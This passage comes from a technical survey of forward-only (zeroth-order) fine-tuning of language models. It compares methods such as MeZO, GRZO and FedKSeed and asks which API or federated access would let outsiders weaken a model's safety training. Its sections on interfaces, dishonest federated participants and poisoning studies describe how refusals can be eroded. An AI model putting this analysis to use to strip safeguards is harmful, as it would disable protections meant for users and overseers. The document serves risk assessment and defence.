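| 2.7 billion | 1.400 (1) | 1.326 (1) | 7.8 | 0.23 |
| 13 billion | 2.702 (1) | 13.638 (4) | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| 30 billion | 5.896 (1) | 45.608 (8) | 32.8 | 63.3 |

The MeZO paper highlights the result for 30 billion weights, where MeZO used half as many GPU-hours as Adam. By the same calculation, MeZO used about 1.6 times as many as Adam at 13 billion weights and more than 30 times as many on the two smaller models, which fit on one GPU under either method. Even at 30 billion weights, Adam would finish sooner, in about eight hours on eight GPUs compared with 33 hours on one GPU for MeZO.

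Malladi and colleagues say that the saving depends heavily on the implementation and isn't inherent to the algorithm. Faster software could help either side. In *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made forward-only training 1.7 to 3.0 times faster than the best existing methods on models with 6.7 to 30 billion weights by adaptively choosing which layers to change at each step.

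### Forward-only methods since 2023

Researchers have tried to reduce the noise in two main ways. Some shift fewer weights or restrict the directions, which lowers the error but may leave out useful changes. Others use extra forward passes or memory to get a better estimate. *ENGINE* (2026), which tries to combine wide and narrow searches, reports a speed-up of up to 2.61 times, counted in forward passes. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (Parfenov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) learns during training which directions to try.

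A less noisy estimate does not always train a better model. Malladi and colleagues rescaled the random shifts in each layer using an estimate of that layer's gradient, a standard way to reduce variance. When they recomputed the scale regularly, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.0% on SST-2 and from 66.7% to 38.7% on TREC. They concluded that variance is not the best guide to fine-tuning speed.

Gains from one paper may also fail to carry over to another model. Liu and colleagues shift and update only the smaller weights, because they found that noise does more damage to large ones. They report that their method is 3.5 times as fast as MeZO on RTE and nine percentage points more accurate. Even if that speed-up held everywhere, 20,000 steps would fall to about 5,700, which is still about nine times Adam's 625. In *GRZO*'s tests on Llama3-8B, the same method scored 73.4 on RTE, slightly below MeZO's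 74.4. It beat MeZO on two of the five tasks and lost on three.

*GRZO* gets more directions from the same two forward passes. MeZO uses one random direction for the whole batch, while GRZO gives each example its own by flipping the signs of rows and columns in a shared set of random numbers. It then weights each direction by the difference between that example's two losses, scaled by how much those differences vary across the batch.

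With B examples in a batch, the main term in the paper's bound on the variance is proportional to (d − 1)/B. The benefit over MeZO depends on c, the average cosine similarity between the examples' gradients. GRZO is equivalent to using about cB + (1 − c) directions. For a batch of 16, this is 16 when all the gradients point the same way but only 2.5 when c is 0.1. Each GRZO step takes 23% longer than a MeZO step. GRZO also has to apply a different shift to each example inside every layer, which requires more control over the model's computation than MeZO does.

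The paper compares these methods on nine of the tasks from the MeZO experiments and runs every method, including Adam, for 20,000 steps. The table gives the average score. FZOO is another recent forward-only method.

| Method | Llama3-8B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, all weights | 84.7 | 78.4 |
| First-order training of a LoRA adapter | 80.6 | 73.8 |
| GRZO | 78.6 | 70.5 |
| FZOO | 76.5 | 70.0 |
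| MeZO | 75.6 | 67.9 |

GRZO closes about a third of the gap in average score between MeZO and Adam on Llama3-8B and about a quarter on OPT-13B. Results vary widely between tasks. On Llama3-8B, GRZO matches Adam on COPA and beats it on DROP (65.0 to 59.4), but trails it on CB (72.0 to 92.0) and WiC (59.8 to 72.6).

These results also suggest that the 2023 comparison was too favorable to MeZO. With OPT-13B, Adam scored 88 on COPA and 94.6 on CB in these newer runs, compared with 79.0 and 83.9 in the MeZO paper. Against the stronger Adam results, MeZO comes within one point of Adam on only two of the nine tasks.

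The baseline for newer forward-only methods can also be too weak. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* found that plain forward-only training performs strongly when its learning rate is well tuned, so some of the reported improvements may come from comparisons with a poorly tuned MeZO. As of October 2026, *StructZO* (Yang, Li and Lin, 2026) still described a substantial gap between forward-only methods and Adam, although its own method narrowed the gap.

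### Adding some backpropagation

The largest improvements come from methods that reintroduce backpropagation. *Addax* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses backpropagation on short examples, where it needs much less memory, and paired loss evaluations on long ones, then combines the two updates. On OPT-13B, it scored 14% higher than MeZO on average and ran 15 times faster, with similar memory use. It also beat Adam on seven of nine tasks with that model. On OPT-30B, it scored over 16% higher than MeZO and ran 30 times faster.

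Most of that speed must come from backpropagation. In the paper's analysis of a version that draws both kinds of batch from all the data, the best weight for the forward-only part is K₀ / (K₀ + dK₁), where K₀ and K₁ are the numbers of examples in the forward-only and first-order batches and d is the number of model parameters. With equal batches and 13 billion parameters, this weight is less than one ten-billionth. However, Li and colleagues found that giving the forward-only part more weight than this improved the final model, and they suggest that its noise discourages overfitting.

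*Trust the Direction, Search the Step* uses backpropagation to choose the direction and two extra loss measurements along it to help decide how far to move. These measurements are not very noisy because there is only one direction to search, so the variance formula gives a factor of 1 (d = 1, n = 1). The paper reports that this often improves on first-order training with a fixed step size. But both mixed methods need gradients from backpropagation, so they do not show that someone with only loss measurements could train a model as quickly.

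## Checking what an interface lets an outside user do

Each step of forward-only training requires measuring the loss at two settings of the weights and then updating the weights. Whether an outside user can do this depends on who chooses the settings, who reads the loss and who applies the update. The table lists who does each of these for seven kinds of interface, roughly in order of increasing access. The last column shows whether an outside user can run paired loss evaluations on the model's weights.

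| Interface | Who chooses the weights | Who reads the loss | Who applies updates | Paired loss evaluation on the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Host | Nobody outside, though the user can score the text | Nobody | No |
| Text with token probabilities | Host | User | Nobody | No |
| Continuous prompt vectors | Host | User, if the host returns probabilities or a loss | User, to the prompt only | No, only on the prompt |
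| Managed fine-tuning job | Host's training program, working from the user's examples | Host, which may report it | Host | No |
| Low-level training API | Host's optimiser, steered by the user's data and settings | User | Host, when the user asks | Little use, because the host computes gradients |
| Server that loads users' adapters | User, within the adapter | User, if the host returns probabilities | User, to the adapter | Yes |
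| Downloadable weights | User | User | User | Yes |

A company may offer several of these interfaces, and the selection may vary by model, so each combination of interface and model needs its own check.

### Text, with or without token probabilities

Most outside users have access only to text. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes GPT-5, Gemini-Pro and Claude as models that developers reach through inference endpoints, without access to gradients or internal states.

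The missing loss is not the main obstacle, because a user who sees only text can still score it, for instance by counting correct answers. Malladi and colleagues showed that MeZO can train on accuracy. The user can also calculate the ordinary loss if the interface returns token probabilities for the user's target answer, not just for the tokens the model generated.

The obstacle is that the host sets the weights, so both measurements in a pair come from the same model. In the two-weight example, the weights stay at (1, 1) and both losses are 4, so the projected gradient is zero for every direction z.

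Noise can hide this. If the host's computation varies slightly, the two measurements might come out as 4.0003 and 3.9998. With ε = 0.001, the formula then gives (4.0003 − 3.9998) / 0.002 = 0.25, which looks like a slope even though z had no part in producing it. Another pair of measurements might give −0.4. Averaging many such pairs brings the result back towards zero, so making more queries doesn't help.

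Many hosts serve more than one version of a model, so a user can measure the loss at more than one setting of the weights. But the host picked those settings, and the user doesn't know how the weights differ between versions, so they can't work out the slope for each weight from the difference in loss. Even a user who had the exact gradient couldn't apply it, because these interfaces have no request that changes the weights.

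Researchers who adapt models through such interfaces therefore train something other than the hosted model. *BBox-Adapter* (2024) trains a separate language model with 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights and combines its scores with the hosted model's output, which improved task performance by up to 6.77%. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) trains a proxy model. It also builds a stand-in for the hosted model from a small number of queries, so training rarely has to call the real one. Accuracy rose from 55.92% to 86.85% with 1.38% of the usual queries. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) uses the hosted model's token scores to reweight the probabilities during generation. These methods can change the final text but leave the hosted model's weights unchanged.

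Other work does use forward-only optimisation on hosted models, but applies it to the input. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes this as the standard way to adapt a closed service, but says it is slow and unstable and requires many API calls. It also finds that newer services such as GPT-4o can be less sensitive to the small input changes the method relies on. Its alternative makes a single pass through the service and then trains a local model, which cuts API calls by over 99.99%.

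### Continuous prompt vectors

Before a language model processes text, it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A user who sends text can only select embeddings from the model's table. An interface that accepts embeddings directly lets the user also try values between those in the table, and shift the input by a small amount in any direction. Embeddings that a user optimises in this way are called a continuous or soft prompt.

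Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, showed that a user could train such a prompt without gradients. They put 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each in front of the input of RoBERTa-large. Searching over all 51,200 numbers would have been too hard, so they searched over 500 and expanded them with a fixed random matrix:

p = p₀ + Av,

where v holds the 500 numbers, A is the random matrix, p₀ is a starting prompt and p is the prompt that goes to the model. The search method, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, draws 20 candidates for v from a normal distribution, gets a loss for each, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. A budget of 8,000 API calls allows 400 rounds. Each call covered the whole training set, which had 16 examples per class.

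The experiment used seven tasks, including sentiment, topic and entailment. For the three tasks that compare two sentences, Sun and colleagues also tried starting from a prompt already trained on MNLI, a large public entailment dataset. The table gives average scores.

| Method | What it changes | Ordinary start | Start from the MNLI prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | Nothing | 62.6 | – |
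| Worked examples in the prompt | Input text | 59.4 | – |
| Prompt tuning with backpropagation | Prompt vectors | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| Black-box tuning | Prompt vectors | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning with backpropagation | All the weights | 78.9 | – |

Sun and colleagues report that black-box tuning beats full fine-tuning, but on average it does so only when it starts from the MNLI prompt, which brings in training data that the fine-tuned model never had. Much of the improvement comes from SNLI, an entailment task very similar to MNLI, where the score rose from 46.6 to 83.8. Without the MNLI prompt, black-box tuning trails fine-tuning by six points but still scores well above the hand-written template, so the search clearly works.

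Paired loss evaluation works here too. *ZIP* (2025) applies SPSA to the prompt of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and compresses the prompt to about 400 trainable numbers. With 20,000 queries, it reached an average accuracy of 64.7% over 13 image tasks, compared with 57.2% for hand-written prompts. The method can work because the user controls the numbers being shifted, and can send p + εz in one request and p − εz in the next while the host's weights stay the same.

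The resulting estimate describes how the loss changes with the prompt, not with the weights. The user has to send the trained prompt with every request, and it has no effect on other users' requests. If such a prompt made a model answer requests it would normally refuse, that would be an attack through the input, as with a cleverly worded text prompt. Neither paper tests this. The models they use, RoBERTa-large and CLIP, have no trained refusals to weaken, and the tasks are all classification.

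To support Sun and colleagues' method, a service would have to accept vectors in place of text and return scores for the possible answers. *ZIP* also needs a service that accepts vectors, but the service only has to return a loss. *ZIP* acknowledges that ChatGPT and Gemini did not support this combination, and presents it as a possible basis for future services. It also compares the assumptions of six "black-box" methods for image-and-text models, including its own. Three of them need an interface that accepts prompt vectors.

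Some software for running open models does accept prompt vectors. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, accepts them through both of its main text endpoints if the operator turns the feature on. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. The warning does not mention safety training. NVIDIA's package for self-hosted models has the same switch, and its *Prompt Embeddings* lists access to the model's embedding layer, or a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite.

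That prerequisite is easy to meet for an open model but hard for a closed one. Sun and colleagues also relied on it, since they built their ordinary starting prompts from the embeddings of random words in the model's vocabulary. *CBP-Tuning* (2025), another method for customising "black-box" models, also requires reading and modifying the values just after the embedding layer. To support these methods, the host of a closed model would have to expose part of the model as well as add a new input format.

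### Managed fine-tuning jobs

In a managed fine-tuning job, the user influences the weights only through the uploaded examples, so they cannot shift the weights by εz, measure the loss there, and then shift the weights the other way.

Google Cloud, for example, lets customers fine-tune Gemini models. As of July 2026, its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* included instructions for starting a job and sample code for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash. The customer picks a base model, uploads a file of examples and can adjust three training settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the recommended learning rate. Google runs the job, displays metrics during training and hosts the tuned model at an address where the customer can send it requests.

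The customer can also keep intermediate versions of the model from one job, each with its own address, and compare them. But the weights of these versions all lie on the path that Google's training took, so the customer can't use them to get the two measurements that SPSA needs.

Labels for whole model families can mislead. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* describes Gemini as one of the families reachable only through inference endpoints, yet Google will train an adapter for some Gemini models on a customer's data. *BBox-Adapter* counts uploading data to a fine-tuning API as one way of adapting a black-box model, because the customer never sees the weights.

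A customer with this kind of access has little reason to want forward-only training, because the host's ordinary training can already weaken refusals.

The table below gives the full timetable for the closure of OpenAI's similar service, from OpenAI's list of deprecations.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning lose the ability to start jobs |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lose it too |
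| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers lose it |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each shut down, along with models tuned from them |

In early December 2026, only organisations that had kept using their fine-tuned models could still start a fine-tuning job. Those that tune GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will normally have about a week to use the resulting model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

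OpenAI's closure notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out arrangements with individual customers. Other users will soon have no way to change a model's weights through OpenAI's API. Google's page doesn't announce a similar closure.

### Low-level training APIs

A managed job hides the training loop from the customer. Low-level training APIs split the loop into separate calls, and the customer chooses when to make each one from their own program. Tinker, one such API, has separate calls for computing gradients, updating the weights, running only the forward pass, and generating text from the trained model.

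The user of such a service can read a loss at any time and has far more influence over the weights than in a managed job, but the weights normally change through the service's own optimiser. According to Thinking Machines' *API Reference*, the user restores earlier weights by giving the address of a saved step.

Fireworks AI offers similar calls and lets the user write the loss function. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* explains how this works without giving the user's program the model:

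1. Fireworks runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability of each token.
2. The user's own computer calculates the loss from these numbers, and then the slope of the loss with respect to each of them.
3. The user's computer sends those slopes back, and Fireworks continues the backpropagation through the model.
4. A separate call updates the weights.

A custom loss needs about 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and can take up to three times as long per step, but it gives the user exact gradients for almost any loss they can write down.

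Forward-only estimates add little to this. On a service like Tinker, the Adam runs in Malladi and colleagues' OPT-13B experiments would need 1,250 calls, two for each step. The MeZO runs would need 40,000 loss measurements, plus the work of shifting the weights before each one. Only the host would benefit from the memory saving.

Forward-only training can also use scores that have no useful slope, such as accuracy. Fireworks requires a custom loss to be differentiable with respect to the log-probabilities, and warns that the gradients will otherwise be zero. But reinforcement learning can also train on such scores, without any forward-only method. In one of Fireworks' examples, the reward for each answer becomes a fixed multiplier on the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss has a slope even though the reward has none.

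Other companies have adopted the same design. Baseten's API has calls for computing gradients, updating weights, generating text from the trained model and downloading a checkpoint. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that can train either an adapter or all of the weights, whereas Tinker trains only LoRA adapters.

When Tinker launched, Thinking Machines described it as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Anyone could already download those models and train them elsewhere, so Tinker provides hardware rather than new access to models. By the time it became generally available in December 2025, it supported Kimi K2, a model with one trillion weights that very few users could train on their own machines (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users can also download the weights they have trained and run them with another provider, outside the original host's control.

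These services seem likely to last longer than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines earned its revenue from Tinker and did not plan to make money from its own new model, Inkling. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) places conditions on the weights the company publishes and on modified versions of them, whether users download them or use them through Tinker. The policy limits what users may do by contract but does not change the training calls.

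### Servers that load a user's adapter

Li and Ding (2026) show in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* that an interface that only runs inference can still allow forward-only training, depending on what a request can contain. They trained models by sending paired loss evaluations to an ordinary vLLM server as inference requests.

They could do this because a server can combine a fixed model with a small adapter while it processes a request. For one weight matrix W, the two requests in a pair use

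W± = W + (P ± εU)Vᵀ,

leaving out a scaling factor. U and V are tall, thin random matrices, and multiplying them gives a shift for every weight in W. P holds the updates from earlier steps. The server never overwrites W. It keeps the adapter's numbers separately and adds their effect during the forward pass. With U and V only two columns wide, a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights needs 20,000 numbers for a shift instead of 25 million.

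The training worked about as well as the existing method it was based on. After 20,000 steps on SST-2 with a 1.3-billion-weight model, average accuracy was 91.4%, against 91.1% for the original implementation. On Qwen3-14B, a complete training step took only 1.16% longer than the same inference without training. The server could process training requests and ordinary requests in the same batch and still answer the ordinary ones with the original model.

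This refines the earlier conclusion that forward-only training has to write to the weights. The stored weights can stay fixed if whoever runs the training chooses the weights that each forward pass effectively uses. Li and Ding could do this because they ran the server. The experiment does not show that a customer of someone else's server could.

For such a customer, the deciding factor is whether the host accepts outside adapters. A vLLM operator normally names the available adapters when starting the server, and users then choose among these approved adapters by name in their requests. vLLM can also load new adapters while it is running, but only if the operator turns this on, and vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns against doing so in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. A host that ignored the warning, opened this feature to customers and returned token probabilities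 would give them the access that forward-only training needs. Customers would also need to know the model's structure to build an adapter that fits, so the model would again probably be an open one.

Li and Ding also suggest that a host could train on its live traffic, though they did not build such a system. The server would answer a small share of requests with slightly shifted weights and use people's feedback as the score. The host would still choose the weights, but outsiders would supply the measurements, as they do in some shared training schemes.

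### Downloadable weights and "black-box" papers

After downloading a model, the user chooses the weights, reads the loss and applies the update without involving a host. Almost all published experiments on forward-only fine-tuning of language models used downloaded weights, including some whose titles suggest otherwise.

Song and Li (2026), in *RoZO*, present a forward-only method for "black-box large language models". It trains a LoRA adapter, which represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Earlier methods shift the weights in arbitrary random directions. RoZO allows only shifts that a small change to B or A could produce:

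Δ = B(ΔA) + (ΔB)A,

where ΔA and ΔB are the small changes. To work out these directions, the program needs the current values of both matrices. It then has to place the shifted adapter in the model before each loss measurement and, after each update, bring the result back to a form that two thin matrices can represent.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large, OPT models with up to 66 billion weights and Cydonia-24B. The researchers ran all of these models on their own processors and tested no hosted model that they could reach only through an API. Song and Li compared methods by peak processor memory, which was 2.82 gigabytes for RoZO and 3.00 gigabytes for MeZO in one test. Only whoever runs the model can measure its memory use or benefit from reducing it.

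*Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) uses the term in a similar way. It trains an adapter for a language-model agent, a program that takes a series of actions to complete a task, and scores only the final answer. Because that score provides no gradient, the paper describes its method as making "black-box parameter updates". But the method shifts the adapter's weights directly and compares the resulting losses.

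The confusion comes from two meanings of "black box". In optimisation, it is a function that someone can evaluate at any point they choose, without having a formula for it or its gradient. In discussions of access, it is a model that someone can query but not open. The difference matters when the "point" is a setting of the model's weights. Song and Li treat the loss as a black box in the first sense, and they can evaluate it at any weights they like because they have the model. A customer with text-only access faces a black box in the second sense and can evaluate the loss at only one setting of the weights. Sun and colleagues' method fits both meanings because its "point" is a prompt, which their imagined service would let the user choose.

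RoZO's results are still useful evidence of what forward-only training can do for someone who controls an adapter. On OPT-13B, RoZO scored 92.4% on SST-2, slightly above MeZO, and 69.8% on CB, about 14 points below full fine-tuning with backpropagation. These figures apply to a user who has downloaded the model or whose host loads adapters on request. They don't show what a user who can only send text could do, despite what the paper's title suggests.

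## Shared training schemes in which outsiders send loss differences

Federated training lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. Usually, a server sends the current model to the participants, who each train it on their own examples and send back the new weights. The server averages these weights and starts another round. In *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) report traffic of 12.76 gigabytes per participant per round for a model with three billion weights.

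Participants in forward-only training can send a random seed and a projected gradient instead of the weights, which makes their messages much smaller. In these schemes, outsiders' paired loss evaluations change a model that other people use.

### FedKSeed: a fixed pool of seeds

In the simplest version, all participants share their seeds and projected gradients, and each one replays everyone's updates on their own copy of the model. The replay soon takes too long, because 30 rounds in which 50 participants take 200 steps each produce 300,000 updates. Qin and colleagues estimate that applying them would take over 60 hours on an Apple M2 chip and over five hours on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre processor.

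Their method, FedKSeed, restricts everyone to the same pool of seeds, 4,096 in most of their experiments. Updates along the same direction simply add up, so the server can keep one running total per seed. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the seed pool and the totals to the participants taking part in that round.
2. Each participant rebuilds the current model from the original weights by computing w = w₀ − η(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …). Here w₀ is the original weights, η is the learning rate, and each a is the total for the direction z that one seed generates.
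3. The participant takes 200 forward-only steps on their own examples, picking a seed from the pool each time and recording it with the projected gradient.
4. The participant sends the 200 pairs to the server, which adds them to the totals.

This comes to 17,988 bytes per round, which matches the sum of 4,096 totals of four bytes each, 200 pairs of eight bytes each, and four bytes for a single seed that generates the whole pool.

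The entire run can move the model in only 4,096 directions, but that seems to be enough. Qin and colleagues tested FedKSeed on Natural Instructions, a collection of written tasks. They gave each of 738 tasks to a different participant and kept 119 others for testing. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. With LLaMA-3B, FedKSeed scored 29.8, compared with 30.2 for forward-only training with unlimited seeds. Federated training of a LoRA adapter with Adam scored 28.1, and full-weight federated training with backpropagation scored 27.9. The first-order methods made one pass over each participant's data per round while FedKSeed took 200 steps, so the small differences in score aren't enough to tell which method is better. But the results extend the evidence for forward-only training beyond tasks with a fixed template and a one-word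 answer.

Later designs also exchange only scalars. In *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Li et al. (2025) fine-tuned a model with billions of weights using about one megabyte of traffic per participant over the whole run. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) sped up training in *Converge Faster, Talk Less* by using estimates of the loss's curvature. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) removed the server in *SeedFlood*. Their participants pass every seed and scalar on to their neighbours until everyone has applied the same updates. The experiments used networks of up to 128 participants. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) builds on FedKSeed's seed pool.

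### FeedSign: one bit per step

Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025), in *FeedSign*, reduced each participant's message to a single bit. At each step, the server announces a seed, and all participants shift their copies of the model along the same direction. Each one measures the two losses and votes on which way the model should move. The server announces the majority's choice, and everyone applies

w ← w − η × sign(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) × z,

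where each s is 1 or −1, the sign of one participant's projected gradient, and n is the number of participants. Every step therefore has the same learning rate and ignores how steep the slope was.

Discarding the size of the slope did not lower the average score. On the 11 tasks from the MeZO experiments, OPT-13B averaged 66.1 with FeedSign and 64.9 when the server averaged the full projected gradients. Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 53.3. Training on pooled data worked better, averaging 69.4 with full-weight MeZO and 72.5 with first-order training.

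Anyone who joins late can catch up by replaying the past votes. Cai and colleagues say that the record of a 10,000-step run takes less than 200 bytes. That seems to be a mistake, because 10,000 one-bit votes take 1,250 bytes, though that is still tiny.

### How participants differ from API users

Participants in these schemes hold a full copy of the model, so they have the same access as someone who has downloaded it. The FedKSeed server stores no weights, and Cai and colleagues note that a FeedSign server could be too small to hold the model.

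An ordinary API user has no copy of the model. To run FedKSeed or FeedSign with its customers, a host would have to give them the weights, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the model closed. So these schemes do not show that someone can train a hosted model by querying it.

These schemes also add little for a participant who only wants a model that doesn't refuse, because that person already has the weights and can train a private copy with any method, including backpropagation. The new risk is that one participant could change the model for everyone else. A host that trained on feedback from its live traffic, as Li and Ding suggest, would face the same risk from its users.

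### Why bounding or trimming each scalar helps

The server can't easily check a projected gradient, because it doesn't have the participant's examples and may not have the model. A dishonest participant, whom researchers call Byzantine, can report any number. If the server takes a plain average, one large enough false number can outweigh everything the honest participants send.

In FeedSign, the server's seed sets the direction of each update, and a participant can only influence whether the model moves forwards or backwards along it. This provides some protection compared with ordinary federated training, where each participant sends a value for every weight and so can choose the direction of their update.

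FeedSign also gives every participant exactly one vote. With five participants, one vote decides the outcome only if the other four split evenly. If each honest participant votes correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five honest participants is right 68% of the time. If one of the five always reverses their vote, this falls to 61%. Training gets slower, but most steps still go the right way.

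*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization* (Neto, Bakshi and colleagues, 2024) describes CyBeR-0, a method that keeps the size of each scalar. The server sorts the numbers it receives for a direction, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. Suppose six honest participants report −5, −4, −4, −3, −3 and −2, and two dishonest ones each report 100. The plain average is 22.4, which would move the model a long way in the wrong direction. Dropping the two highest and two lowest numbers leaves an average of −3, close to the honest average of −3.5.

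This works as long as the server drops at least as many numbers from each end as there are dishonest participants. Every remaining number then lies within the range of the honest ones, so dishonest participants can still pull the average towards one end of that range but not outside it.

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) extends CyBeR-0 to other ways of combining the scalars and proves convergence for more general losses and for participants with different kinds of data. The proof does not cover the paper's language-model experiments, which used one direction per step. For nine honest participants, 20,000 steps and 95% confidence, it requires about 1,000 directions per step. The conference version, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large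 Language Models*, calls the method FedByZO.

Trimming reduces privacy because the server has to compare individual contributions, which some participants may want to hide. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar (2025) note that earlier methods combining privacy with robustness fail when participants have different kinds of data.

### Tests with dishonest participants

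Cai and colleagues had five participants, one of them dishonest, train OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million weights. They compared FeedSign with plain averaging of the projected gradients. The table gives accuracy for SST-2 and RTE, F1 for SQuAD and DROP, and the average over all 11 tasks.

| Task | Untrained | Averaging, all honest | Averaging, one dishonest | FeedSign, all honest | FeedSign, one dishonest |
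|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| RTE | 53.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD | 9.5 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| DROP | 4.4 | 17.2 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42.4 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 54.3 |

The dishonest participant lowered FeedSign's score by 1.4 points on average and plain averaging's by 2.8, but the attacks were different. The participant always reversed their vote in FeedSign, which Cai and colleagues consider the most damaging option, and sent random numbers in plain averaging. Other attacks could damage plain averaging more, so the test may understate FeedSign's advantage.

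The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, an image test with 100 categories. With one dishonest participant out of five, a vision model trained with FeedSign scored 40.8%, compared with 10.9% for plain averaging. In another image experiment with 25 participants, FeedSign held up against two dishonest participants, but three disrupted its training.

Both CyBeR-0 papers tested RoBERTa-large with a quarter of the participants dishonest, two of eight in 2024 and three of 12 in 2025. The dishonest participants knew what the honest ones were sending. The table shows accuracy when the participants had different mixes of examples. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across four attacks.

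| Task | 2024, all honest | 2024, a quarter dishonest | 2025, all honest | 2025, a quarter dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| TREC | 95.8 | 78.2 | 94.7 | 87.7 |
| SNLI | 84.6 | 60.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |

Trimming protected SST-2 almost completely but left large drops in accuracy on the other two tasks, especially in 2024. Trimming is harder when participants hold different mixes of data, because an honest participant with unusual examples also sends unusual numbers, which the server may drop. When Neto and colleagues gave every participant a similar mix, accuracy under attack was 92.1% on TREC and 80.0% on SNLI.

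The 2025 paper's better scores probably come from its milder data imbalance rather than a better defence. Both papers trimmed the scalars in the same way in these tests, but the 2024 paper gave each participant a separate set of labels. With similar mixes of data and a similar attack, the two papers' results are within a point of each other on all three tasks.

Accuracy also depends on the share of dishonest participants. In a separate test on SST-2 with 16 participants and very uneven data, Egger and colleagues measured 90% accuracy with two dishonest participants, 89% with four and 78% with six.

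Trimming scalars can work better than trimming full gradients. Egger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ten dishonest participants out of 40. Under the most damaging attack, CyBeR-0 reached 69.9% accuracy, while the same trimming applied to full gradients reached 41.7%. Neto and colleagues suggest that random directions leave dishonest participants less freedom to alter the update. An extra step that blends each participant's numbers with similar ones raised the full-gradient result to 58.5%, but it lowered CyBeR-0's to 58.9% because one attack targeted the blending.

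### Task accuracy and safety

These tests measured only how well the model did its task, not refusals or any other safety behaviour. The language models had no safety training to weaken.

The dishonest participants also tried to stop the model from learning, whereas someone who wants to weaken its refusals needs the model to still work afterwards. Trimming removes extreme numbers, but a projected gradient measured on harmful examples may not be extreme. The accuracy results therefore don't show whether a minority of participants could weaken a shared model's refusals through forward-only training.

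Researchers have measured safety in ordinary federated fine-tuning, where participants send updated weights or adapters. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that participants who trained on harmful data could significantly weaken the shared model's safety training, and that the server could hardly distinguish their updates from those of honest participants. In the paper's defence, the server gives the finished model another round of safety training before releasing it, rather than trying to identify the harmful participants.

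A model can also become less safe without anyone intending it. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that everyday data, such as a developer's work on vulnerable code, can severely weaken a small model's refusals during federated training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained Llama2-7B to refuse requests about particular groups, such as lawyers. When they made up 20% of the participants, the model's general safety score tended to fall, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of safety examples in the combined data.

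Defences designed for language models are still developing. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that existing robust methods are often unstable with large language models' updates, and looks for signs of malicious training in the LoRA updates themselves. *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits suspicious contributions separately in each part of the model, and improved two safety scores by 0.41% and 0.64% over the best existing defences.

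## Checking whether forward-only updates weaken safety training

Someone with a model's weights could check this directly by measuring its attack success rate before and after fine-tuning it on an ordinary task using only forward passes. As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have done this. Malladi and colleagues reported only task scores, and their models did not refuse harmful requests to begin with.

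It is hard to predict whether forward-only updates will weaken safety training. First-order fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Forward-only updates are much noisier and might do more damage. But they come from losses measured at shifted weights, which some researchers argue makes the trained behaviour harder to disturb.

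### The average effect on refusals

Let h be the gradient of a second loss, the refusal loss, which rises as the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. A forward-only step on the task changes the weights by −η(g · z)z, so it changes the refusal loss by about −η(g · z)(h · z). Averaged over random directions, this change is −η(g · h), the same as for a plain first-order step at the same learning rate.

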